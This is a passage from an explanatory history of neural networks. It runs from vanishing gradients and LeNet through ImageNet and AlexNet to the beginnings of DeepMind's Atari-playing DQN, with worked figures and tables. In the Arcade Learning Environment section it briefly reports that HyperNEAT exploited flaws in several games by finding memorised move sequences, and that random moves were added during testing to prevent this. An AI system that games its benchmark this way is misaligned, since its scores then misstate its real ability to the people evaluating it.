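Large weights could make up for the loss in principle, since each layer also multiplies the slope by a weight, and 4 × 0.25 is 1. But if the unit below has an output near 1, a weight of 4 pushes the next unit's sum to about 4, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.018 and the product is only 0.07. If the sums stay near zero, slightly larger weights make the corrections far too big. A weight of 6 multiplies them by 1.5 at each layer, or by about 26 over eight layers.

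Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. He was mainly interested in recurrent networks, which process speech or text by feeding their hidden units' outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. Backpropagating through a recurrent network that reads 100 words is like backpropagating through 100 layers. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached similar conclusions in 1994. They showed that if a recurrent network holds a piece of information firmly enough to resist noise, the slopes that connect later errors to that information must shrink.

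The table above exaggerates the problem for some networks. A real layer has many paths back from the output, and their contributions add up. The curve also matters. LeCun's group used a stretched version of another S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, scaled so that a signal passing through a unit would normally keep about the same size. They also gave units with more inputs smaller starting weights. The vanishing gradient is therefore a good explanation for the failure of deep sigmoid networks and of recurrent networks on long sequences, but a weaker one for why nobody built a LeNet for photographs.

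### Data and computers

A LeNet for photographs would have taken too long to train. LeNet-5 needed two or three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. A 256 × 256 photograph has 64 times as many pixels as LeNet-5's input, and a convolutional network repeats its calculation at every position. Even without extra filters for the greater variety of things in photographs, training would have taken four to six months on the same processor, and researchers usually have to train a network many times to find good settings.

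The group working on digit recognition had run into the same limit earlier. In 1989 a network like LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more digits than the group had, so they did not consider one. That year they also cited a speech network by Alex Waibel, with about 18,000 connections, that had taken 18 days to train on a small supercomputer. Bell Laboratories had special chips that could run an earlier LeNet at more than 1,000 characters per second, but ordinary computers improved so fast that such chips soon became obsolete. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural nets "inextricable from hardware".

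More data would also have helped. LeNet-5's error kept falling as its training set grew from 15,000 digits to 30,000 and then 60,000. Digits were relatively easy to collect because banks and the post office had a use for them. Large sets of labelled photographs did not exist, and according to Understanding AI, neural networks did poorly when researchers tried them on bigger and more complicated images.

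Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) note in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that the cost of the relevant computation fell by a factor of trillions between the 1960s and the 2010s. They call this an incomplete explanation because researchers also found many ways to improve training.

### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy tried to measure how much those methods helped on their own. He rebuilt the 1989 zip code network and trained it on a laptop, which took about 90 seconds instead of three days.

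The original digits were probably lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details, such as which maps in the first layer fed which maps in the second. His copy made 4.09% errors, against 5.0% in 1989. He then added modern methods one after another and kept each change:

| Change | Test error |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
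| Error measure based on the probability given to the right digit | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and keeps weights small | 3.59% |
| Copies of the digits shifted by up to one pixel, and more passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler unit | 1.59% |

Mistakes fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost twelve days in 1989.

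The largest drop in error came with the shifted copies. LeCun's group was already using a similar method, training on distorted digits, by 1998. The simpler unit, called a ReLU, outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope does not shrink the signal when the sum is positive. Karpathy found that switching to it made no substantial difference in the original network. This is consistent with the idea that vanishing gradients were not what limited a network with three hidden layers.

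More data also helped. Training on 50,000 digits reduced the error to 2.74% without the new methods and to 1.25% with them. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He expected further gains to require a larger network, which a researcher in 1989 would have needed a bigger computer to train.

With 2,007 test digits, small differences in error, such as a rise from 4.09% to 4.38%, are well within chance. Karpathy also checked each change on the same test digits, which probably makes the final error look slightly better than it is. Still, the fall from 82 mistakes to 32 is too big to dismiss, and it shows that researchers in 1989 could have done much better on digits with the computers they had.

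### The appeal of support vector machines

While neural networks were hard to scale up, a rival method, the support vector machine, became popular. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on both sides. Only the training examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position.

A straight boundary cannot compute exclusive or from the two inputs alone, but it can if their product is added as a third input. If the inputs are −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, their product is −1 exactly when they differ, so a threshold on the product is enough. An image has far too many products to list. A 28 × 28 image has 307,720 products of two pixels and about 16 billion products of four. Support vector machines avoid computing each product by multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and raising the sum to a power. This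 gives the same answer as comparing the full lists of products, with suitable weights.

Finding the widest gap is a problem with no inferior local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same boundary. Training LeNet-5, by contrast, used five learning rates over twenty passes through the data, random starting weights, and choices about the number of layers and feature maps.

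There was also a theory of how well a learning method should do on new examples. LeCun and colleagues give it in this form:

test error − training error ≈ k × (C / P)^α

P is the number of training examples, C is the capacity of the method (roughly, how many different patterns it can fit), k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 1, doubling the data halves the gap between training and test error. A method with too much capacity for its data can memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Support vector machines control capacity through the width of the margin between classes, and this theory was a large part of their appeal.

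Many researchers took the theory to mean that a network with more weights than training examples was bound to fail. The 1998 digit comparison already contained evidence against this. An ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units has about 795,000 weights, thirteen for every training image, yet it had an error rate of 4.5%, slightly lower than that of a network with 300 hidden units. LeCun and colleagues admitted they did not understand why. They guessed that weights start small and grow only gradually, so that a large network behaves at first like a simple one. Leech and colleagues call the fear of large networks a misapplication of the theory and think it kept the field working with networks that were too small.

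Support vector machines and neural networks were similarly accurate. On MNIST, one group got an error rate of 1.4% with an ordinary support vector machine, and another got 1.1%. The best variant reached 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5 trained with distorted copies of the images. The ordinary version's result was impressive because it used no knowledge of which pixels were neighbours. But it needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, against roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. Another version needed only 650,000 and had an error rate of 1.1%.

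Some of the main researchers on both sides worked at Bell Laboratories. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed support vector machines there, wrote *Learning Algorithms for Classification* with LeCun, Jackel and others. It was an early comparison of digit readers on training time and memory as well as accuracy. By LeCun's account, support vector machines beat LeNet-1, and this pushed his group to develop LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. The same competition drew other researchers away from neural networks.

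### How far the field's standing fell

The best-known evidence of neural networks' low standing is a remark by the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was correlated with rejection. The remark became an inside joke among researchers. Nobody seems to have published the counts behind it, and the conference did not publish the titles of rejected submissions, which would be needed to check it. It is better treated as evidence of what researchers believed about their field than as a measurement of rejection rates.

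Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in 2008 and got the impression from the lecture and the textbook that neural networks had become a "backwater". Many computer vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy problem and did not expect neural networks to compete with hand-designed features on photographs. They had some reason for doubt, since Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and the few others who kept working on neural networks had little success through the early 2000s on the tests that vision researchers cared about.

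### Progress during the decline

Results on digit recognition kept improving. The best MNIST error fell from 0.7% in the 1998 comparison, where three LeNet-4 networks voted together, to the 0.4% that Simard and colleagues reported in 2003.

The cheque reader is stronger evidence, because banks had to decide whether it was worth paying for. It must find the amount among the other numbers on a cheque, then separate the digits. The system generates many possible cuts, and LeNet-5 scores each piece as one of 95 characters or as rubbish. The system then discards sequences that are not valid amounts and picks the best-scoring one that remains. People wrote the rules for finding the amount and generating the cuts, so the system learned only part of the task.

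Banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth having if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to a person. LeCun and colleagues' system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Their previous system had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. They credit the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the rules for valid amounts, and a design that made the system easier to adjust. Banks in the United States started using it in June 1996. Their paper gives the volume as millions of cheques a day in three passages and millions a month in a fourth, so the system's exact market share is hard to determine.

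In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that Wang and Raj list as the solution to the vanishing gradient problem for such networks. Its main part is a memory cell that passes its content to itself at each time step through a connection with a fixed weight of 1 and no sigmoid. An error signal going back along this connection is multiplied by 1 at every step, so it stays the same size. With an ordinary sigmoid unit and a weight of 1, the signal would shrink to at most a quarter of its size at each step, and to less than 10^-600 of its original size after 1,000 steps.

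A cell that only kept its content would be useless, so LSTM adds gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply what goes into the cell and what comes out. The network learns through training when to store something and when to use it. In simple artificial tests, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, but LSTM came into wide commercial use only in the 2010s.

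## How deep networks overtook other methods in speech and vision, 2006–2012

In October 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points. It is named after Alex Krizhevsky, the graduate student who was lead author of the paper on it. Within two years, nearly all the teams in the contest used similar networks. Deep networks had already overtaken older methods in speech recognition and on some smaller image tasks before AlexNet won. The work behind those results goes back to 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto found a new way to start training a deep network.

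### Pretraining one layer at a time

Deep networks of sigmoid units usually learned badly from random starting weights. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006), Hinton and Salakhutdinov studied autoencoders, which compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. They reported that gradient descent worked well on these networks only if the initial weights were close to a good solution.

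Their way of finding such weights was to train one layer at a time, without labels. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, used the same approach. Each step trains a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units (at first, the pixels) and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. An image switches some hidden units on. The hidden units then produce a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction switches hidden units on in turn. Each weight connects one pixel to one hidden unit, and it changes like this:

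change = η × (pixel × hidden unit, for the image − pixel × hidden unit, for the reconstruction)

Suppose the pixel and the hidden unit are both on for the real image, but the pixel is off in the reconstruction. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so the weight goes up by η. The hidden unit is then more likely to turn the pixel on next time. Once the reconstructions resemble the images, the two products cancel and the weights stop changing on average.

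The first layer's weights are then fixed, and its hidden units provide the input for training the second layer in the same way. Once all the layers are pretrained, ordinary training adjusts the whole network. Pretraining doesn't send error signals through many layers, so vanishing gradients aren't a problem at that stage. It can also use unlabelled images, which were much easier to get than labelled ones.

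The first results were modest. Papernotes' *DBN*, an online summary of the work, gives the pretrained network's error on the MNIST digits as 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. Simard and colleagues had reached 0.4% three years earlier, but their network was convolutional and trained on distorted digits, and Hinton's was neither. The 2006 papers mattered more for persuading some researchers that deep networks were worth trying again.

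Researchers later found that pretraining was usually unnecessary. One reason was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the simpler unit that Karpathy tried in his copy of the 1989 network. Ignoring the effect of the weights, an error signal keeps its full size when it passes through eight active ReLUs, but shrinks almost to nothing through eight sigmoid layers.

Better starting weights also helped. If a unit adds up 100 inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a random weight of about 0.01, the sum will typically be about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The signal shrinks tenfold at each such layer, or by a factor of 100 million over eight layers. With weights of about 0.1, the signal stays about the same size. LeCun's group had followed a similar rule in the 1990s, and in 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a version that also took account of the error signals sent backward through the network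 during training.

The third change was a larger supply of labelled data, which mattered because pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left unsupervised pretraining out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, although they expected it to help (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they wrote that many researchers had been wrong to think deep networks were too hard to train from random weights. Hinton's 2006 papers had probably encouraged that belief.

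### Speech recognition

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into short overlapping slices, one every hundredth of a second. A statistical model called a Gaussian mixture estimated how well each slice matched each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds. A second model, which gave the probability of one fragment following another, then helped to find the most likely words. Researchers replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network and kept the rest. The network took several neighbouring slices as input and gave a probability for each fragment.

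Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton tried this in 2009 on TIMIT, a standard collection of sentences read aloud. Their pretrained network got 23.0% of the basic speech sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result they compared it with. A later version got 20.7% wrong. But TIMIT contains only a few hours of clearly spoken sentences, so nobody could be sure the method would work on ordinary conversation.

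In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tested a deep network on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The network had seven hidden layers and trained on 309 hours of calls. On a separate test set, its share of wrong words was 18.5%, about a third lower than the older system's 27.4%. Both systems had trained on the same calls, so the gain did not come from extra data. Companies could also adopt the method easily, because they had to change only one component of their recognisers. Google was using a deep network for voice recognition on Android phones in 2012.

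Graphics chips (GPUs) made these networks practical. The units in a layer compute their sums independently, so a GPU, with hundreds of small processors for drawing different parts of a screen, can calculate many sums at once. In 2006, Nvidia released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech network in 2009, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. CUDA downloads peaked that year and fell for the next three.

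### GPU-trained image networks

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, used GPUs to train a fully connected network with five hidden layers and about 12 million weights on MNIST. They used plain backpropagation without pretraining, and distorted the training digits differently on each pass. The network got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, five fewer digits than the 0.4% Simard and colleagues had reported. The improvement was tiny, but the group had used an old method and an architecture that ignored the layout of an image. The main changes since the 1980s were the size of the network and the amount of training.

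In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at the Swiss lab IDSIA published fast GPU code for convolutional networks. The same year, several of their networks combined won a competition to recognise German traffic signs with an error of 0.54%, while people tested on the same images averaged 1.16%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cite this work and acknowledge that AlexNet's layout resembles one of the IDSIA designs.

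These results left vision researchers unconvinced because most of them worked on photographs of everyday scenes, where an object can be small, half hidden or next to something else. A traffic sign has a fixed shape and colours chosen to be easy to see, and the competition images were cropped around the sign, so it was reasonable to doubt that the method would carry over to such photographs.

### How ImageNet was built

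The photographs came from a project that had little to do with neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who moved to Princeton in 2007, had already built a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen programs do better with more varied training images. After reading an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, she decided to collect pictures of nearly all of them. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far.

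Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team found the images. A search engine would return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures for one query, so the team also searched with related words added, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for a whippet, and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

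People then had to check every picture. Li first planned to hire students, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Several workers voted on whether each picture showed the object. Workers disagree more about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat, so the team varied the number of votes by category. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five wrong labels.

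ImageNet eventually held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. When Li's team presented it at a vision conference in 2009, the organisers put it in a poster session, and it attracted little attention. Li then started an annual contest to create interest in it.

### The contest in 2010 and 2011

The contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. The best-known earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. A photograph often shows several things but has only one official label, so each program could name five objects per image. The "top-5 error" is the percentage of test images whose official label was not among the five.

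The 2010 winner, a team led by NEC, had an error of 28.2%. Its program measured small patches of each image with hand-designed features, such as edge directions, combined these measurements into a long list of numbers and classified the list with a support vector machine. A Xerox team won in 2011 with a similar approach and an error of 25.8%. Only four teams entered that year, down from eleven, and Li began to wonder whether the contest was too hard for the methods available.

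Progress was better than it looked from the winning scores. The Xerox team's system had improved a lot since 2010, when its error rate was 33.6%. But the best entry with hand-designed features in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds that year, which may have made the test harder. Even so, there was no sign that the established methods were about to improve much.

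### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The sizes of the layers give these approximate numbers of weights:

| Layer | Contents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
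| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 37.7 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
| Output | 1,000 units, one per category | 4.1 million |

The last number in each filter size is the number of maps the filter takes as input. For the first layer, these maps are the image's red, green and blue values. After the first, second and fifth layers, the network shrinks its maps by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 block (max pooling).

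AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, which Krizhevsky and colleagues round to 60 million. More than 95% of them are in the fully connected layers, but the convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic because they apply the same filters at many positions.

Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half the filters. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers, so filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input from only half of the previous layer's maps. Training took five to six days for about 90 passes through the images.

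On a small set of images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped activation function. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered rectified units the most important of their network's unusual features and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without them. Karpathy found no real benefit from rectified units in the small digit network of 1989, which is consistent with the units mainly helping larger networks train faster.

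With 60 million weights and 1.2 million images, the network could easily have memorised its examples. The researchers therefore enlarged the training data by cutting random 224 × 224 patches out of the 256 × 256 images and mirroring some of them, which by their count gave up to 2,048 versions of each image. They also varied the colours to imitate changes in lighting. The computer's main processor prepared these versions while the graphics cards processed the previous batch, so the extra data took almost no extra time.

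Dropout gave every unit in the first two fully connected layers a 50% chance of being switched off each time the network processed a training image. A unit therefore could not rely on any particular other unit, and had to learn something useful in many combinations. In testing, all the units were on, but the network halved their outputs to keep the sums about the same size as in training. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

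Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested how much some of the parts helped by removing them or replacing them with simpler versions. The table gives the reduction in error from each part, in percentage points. Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess.

| Part | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters per layer, on two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Damping a unit when units in neighbouring maps are very active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
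| Overlapping blocks in max pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of a test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Varying the colours | more than 1 | not given |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |

The first row probably understates the benefit of more filters. The smaller network kept its last convolutional layer at full size, so it was more than half as large as the full one.

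None of these parts explains much of AlexNet's lead by itself, and the four top-5 figures add up to only 4 points, though adding them is crude because the parts may interact. The researchers gave no error rates for AlexNet without dropout or without the shifted and mirrored images. They reported only that it overfitted substantially in both cases and that, without the extra images, they would have had to use a much smaller network. Much of the lead therefore probably came from being able to train a big network at all.

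### The result

The error rates usually quoted for the 2012 contest are 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. AlexNet's figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole of ImageNet.

| System in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, several classifiers averaged | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
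| Five averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven averaged, two with extra training data | 15.3% |

The fairest comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, a 37% reduction in error, because both entries used only the contest's own training images. A single network would still have won by 8 percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the 2017 prologue that they had "almost halved" the error rate, which is somewhat generous even for the 15.3% entry.

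AlexNet also led on the 2010 test, which came before the organisers added the dog breeds, so the breeds do not explain its lead. Its error on that test was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result from any other method. It was also ahead on a much larger set with 10,184 categories, though its top-5 error there was still high, at 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best earlier system.

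Errors continued to fall after 2012. This table combines the official results up to 2014, from Russakovsky and colleagues, with later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
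| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 37% |

AlexNet brought the largest fall in percentage points, but the falls in 2014 and 2015 were larger in relative terms. Given those later results, AlexNet looks more like the start of a period of rapid improvement than a single jump. Errors fell by a third or more in most years of that period.

ResNet was the first winner to go below the human error of about 5%. That comparison deserves some caution because the human figure rests mainly on one person, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test images. Much of the difficulty for a person also lies in remembering 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog, which is easy for a program. *Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that the classification contest ended in 2017, when there was little left to measure.

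### How new AlexNet was

Little in AlexNet's design was new. Like LeCun's networks of the 1990s, it had convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and it learned by backpropagation. It had one more layer than LeNet-5 and a thousand times as many weights. Simard's group had trained on distorted images in 2003, Cireşan's had trained convolutional networks on GPUs, and Vinod Nair and Hinton had written about rectified units in 2010. Dropout was recent, but it also came from Hinton's group and appeared in a separate paper.

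A rough calculation shows that training AlexNet was far out of LeCun's reach in 1998. LeNet-5 needs about 400,000 multiplications to read a digit, while the layer sizes above imply that AlexNet needs about 720 million to process a photograph. Counting repeats, LeNet-5 was trained on 1.2 million digits and AlexNet on about 108 million photographs. Multiplied together, these two ratios mean that AlexNet took about 160,000 times as much computation to train. LeNet-5 took two or three days to train on one processor of its time, so AlexNet would have taken roughly a thousand years. A supercomputer would have been much faster, but there was also no set of a million labelled photographs to train on.

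Fourteen years passed between LeNet-5 and the winning network, but the necessary data and hardware had both been available for only about a year. The contest data appeared in 2010, and Cireşan's group was using the same model of graphics card in 2011. Someone could perhaps have won the contest with a convolutional network a year earlier, but nobody had entered one, possibly in part because the field had a low opinion of neural networks.

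Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years and called Li's data set "the essential missing ingredient". The speech results suggest that a new data set was essential for vision but not for neural networks in general. In 2011 the Microsoft group made a large gain on recordings that other researchers had used for years, by using a deeper network and the computing power to train it.

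### How vision researchers responded

Before the contest, neural network papers had trouble getting into vision conferences. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They were on one side of the argument, but the complaint reflects many vision researchers' belief that a good system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. Even Li, who had thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact", was surprised by the contest results.

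Krizhevsky presented the work to a full room at a vision conference in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Others were impressed but wondered whether the method would also work for finding and outlining objects in a scene, whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether gradient descent would reliably find good weights.

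The 2013 ImageNet contest showed that other teams could reproduce AlexNet's result. Twenty-four teams entered, more than in the first three years combined, and most used deep convolutional networks. Nine had a lower error than AlexNet's 16.4%. Some of the nine had lost to AlexNet in 2012. A University of Amsterdam team cut its error from 29.6% with hand-designed features in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013. Oxford's team went from 27.0% in 2012 to 7.3% in 2014, when it used networks with up to 19 layers.

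Deep networks took a little longer to overtake other methods at finding objects. The organisers added this task in 2013, and that year's winner still relied mostly on hand-designed features, with a convolutional network to adjust the scores. It scored 22.6%, where 100% means finding every object without false alarms. In 2014 a system based on convolutional networks had the best score, 43.9%. Most of the improvement came from better methods. The 2014 teams also had more training data, but Russakovsky and colleagues compared systems with and without it and found that each addition of data raised scores by only about 1 to 4 points.

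Companies reacted even faster than universities. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company with no products so that a larger firm could buy it and hire them. Google bought it within months, for $44 million according to Understanding AI. That was more than DARPA had approved for its entire neural network programme in the late 1980s, not adjusted for inflation. Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years and kept his post in Toronto.

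## How DeepMind's Atari player worked and what it scored, 2013–2015

DeepMind's Atari player, the deep Q-network (DQN), used a convolutional network, as AlexNet did. Unlike the speech and vision systems of 2009–2012, it learned by reinforcement, without labels. Most researchers in reinforcement learning had avoided neural networks since the late 1990s. The first version of DQN, in 2013, learned seven games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*.

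### TD-Gammon and the stall after it

The last big success of this kind had been in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that took in a board position and estimated how the game would end. For each side in turn, the program rolled the dice, scored every legal move with the network and played the best one.

Tesauro trained the network with temporal-difference learning, which compares successive estimates. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 60% one move later. The first estimate was probably too low, so the procedure adjusts the weights to bring it closer to the second. It also makes smaller corrections to the estimates before that. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

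The weights started at random, and early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games and had won a computer championship in 1989. This network received only the number of checkers at each location. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, the program became good enough to play some of the world's best players:

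| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Former world champion Bill Robertie | 40 | lost by 1 point |

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, slightly overstated TD-Gammon's success when it said that the program had outperformed the best human players and had learned entirely by reinforcement learning and self-play. TD-Gammon narrowly lost all three series, and *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) reports that it reached only a "strong intermediate level" with raw board input.

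Researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers had less success, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Dice lead the game into varied positions, so a program explores automatically. They also make the value of similar positions vary smoothly, since a small change on the board rarely decides the game.

Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, gave another reason for doubt. They started with a network of about 4,000 weights, all zero, and improved it by simple hill-climbing, in which a changed network replaces the champion if it plays better. This produced a competitive player without backpropagation or temporal-difference learning. Since such a crude method worked, the game itself probably accounted for some of TD-Gammon's success.

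Leemon Baird showed in 1995, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in 1997, that some combinations of reinforcement learning and function fitting can diverge, meaning that the estimates keep getting worse instead of settling. Most of the field turned to linear methods, which estimate value as a weighted sum of features and have better convergence guarantees. Neural networks also had a poor practical record in game playing. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface from 2020, Plaat recalls that they were widely considered too slow and inaccurate, and that many master's theses by "stubborn students" had confirmed this.

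The closest forerunner of DQN was neural fitted Q-learning, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005. It trained a network on all recorded experience at once, so each round of training took more computation as the data grew. It also retrained the network from scratch over hundreds of rounds, which made large networks impractical. In 2010 Riedmiller and Sascha Lange applied the method to images after compressing them with an autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained without reward information, so it could not favour the details that mattered for the task. Riedmiller later co-authored both DQN papers.

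### The Arcade Learning Environment

Atari games became a research test through the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling described in a 2013 paper. The software imitates an Atari 2600 console. Sixty times a second, it sends a learning program a picture of 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. The program can choose from up to 18 joystick actions, and its reward is the change in the score.

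Game designers made the Atari games to be difficult for people, so researchers could not shape the task to suit their method. The games also differ a lot. A program can play Pong well by tracking the ball, but this does not help with shooting submarines in Seaquest. If one method does well on many games with the same settings, the researchers probably did not build much knowledge of any of them into it.

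Bellemare's group first tried linear methods with several sets of hand-designed features, which removed the static background and treated each of the 128 colours separately. Many games draw each type of object in its own colour, so the features nearly gave the program a list of objects and their positions.

If a game always starts the same way and contains no randomness, the same moves always produce the same result, so a program can score well just by finding one lucky sequence. An evolutionary method called HyperNEAT exploited design flaws in several games this way. DeepMind's researchers made 5% of DQN's moves random during testing, so a memorised sequence would soon have failed.

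### Actions, rewards and the Bellman equation

The state is what a reinforcement learning program knows about its situation, which for DQN meant recent screens. Each action brings a reward (often 0) and a new state. The program's aim is to make the total future reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number just below 1, which DeepMind set to 0.99 in 2015. DQN chose about 15 actions a second, so a point that arrived 100 actions later, or about seven seconds, counted as 0.37 of a point. A point that arrived a minute later counted as about a ten-thousandth of a point.

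Q(s, a) stands for the largest discounted total that a player can expect after taking action a in state s. If a program knew this number for every action, it could play as well as possible by always taking the action with the highest one. The Bellman equation relates the number for one state to the numbers for the next:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is any action available there. The average is taken over any randomness in the game. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly corrects them to make the two sides of the equation agree.

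Suppose the program moves the bat in Breakout, a game in which a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the ball hits a brick:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward | 1 |
| Highest estimate for any action in the next state | 2.0 |
| Target: 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 | 2.98 |
| Current estimate for the move | 2.5 |
| Error: 2.98 − 2.5 | 0.48 |

The move turned out slightly better than expected, so the estimate should go up. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises by 0.048 to 2.548. The program does not correct its estimates for other actions in that state, because it did not try them.

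These corrections gradually carry a reward back to the moves that led to it. In the next example, a player makes three moves and gets one point after the last. All estimates start at 0, and to keep the numbers simple each correction removes the whole error:

| After game | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

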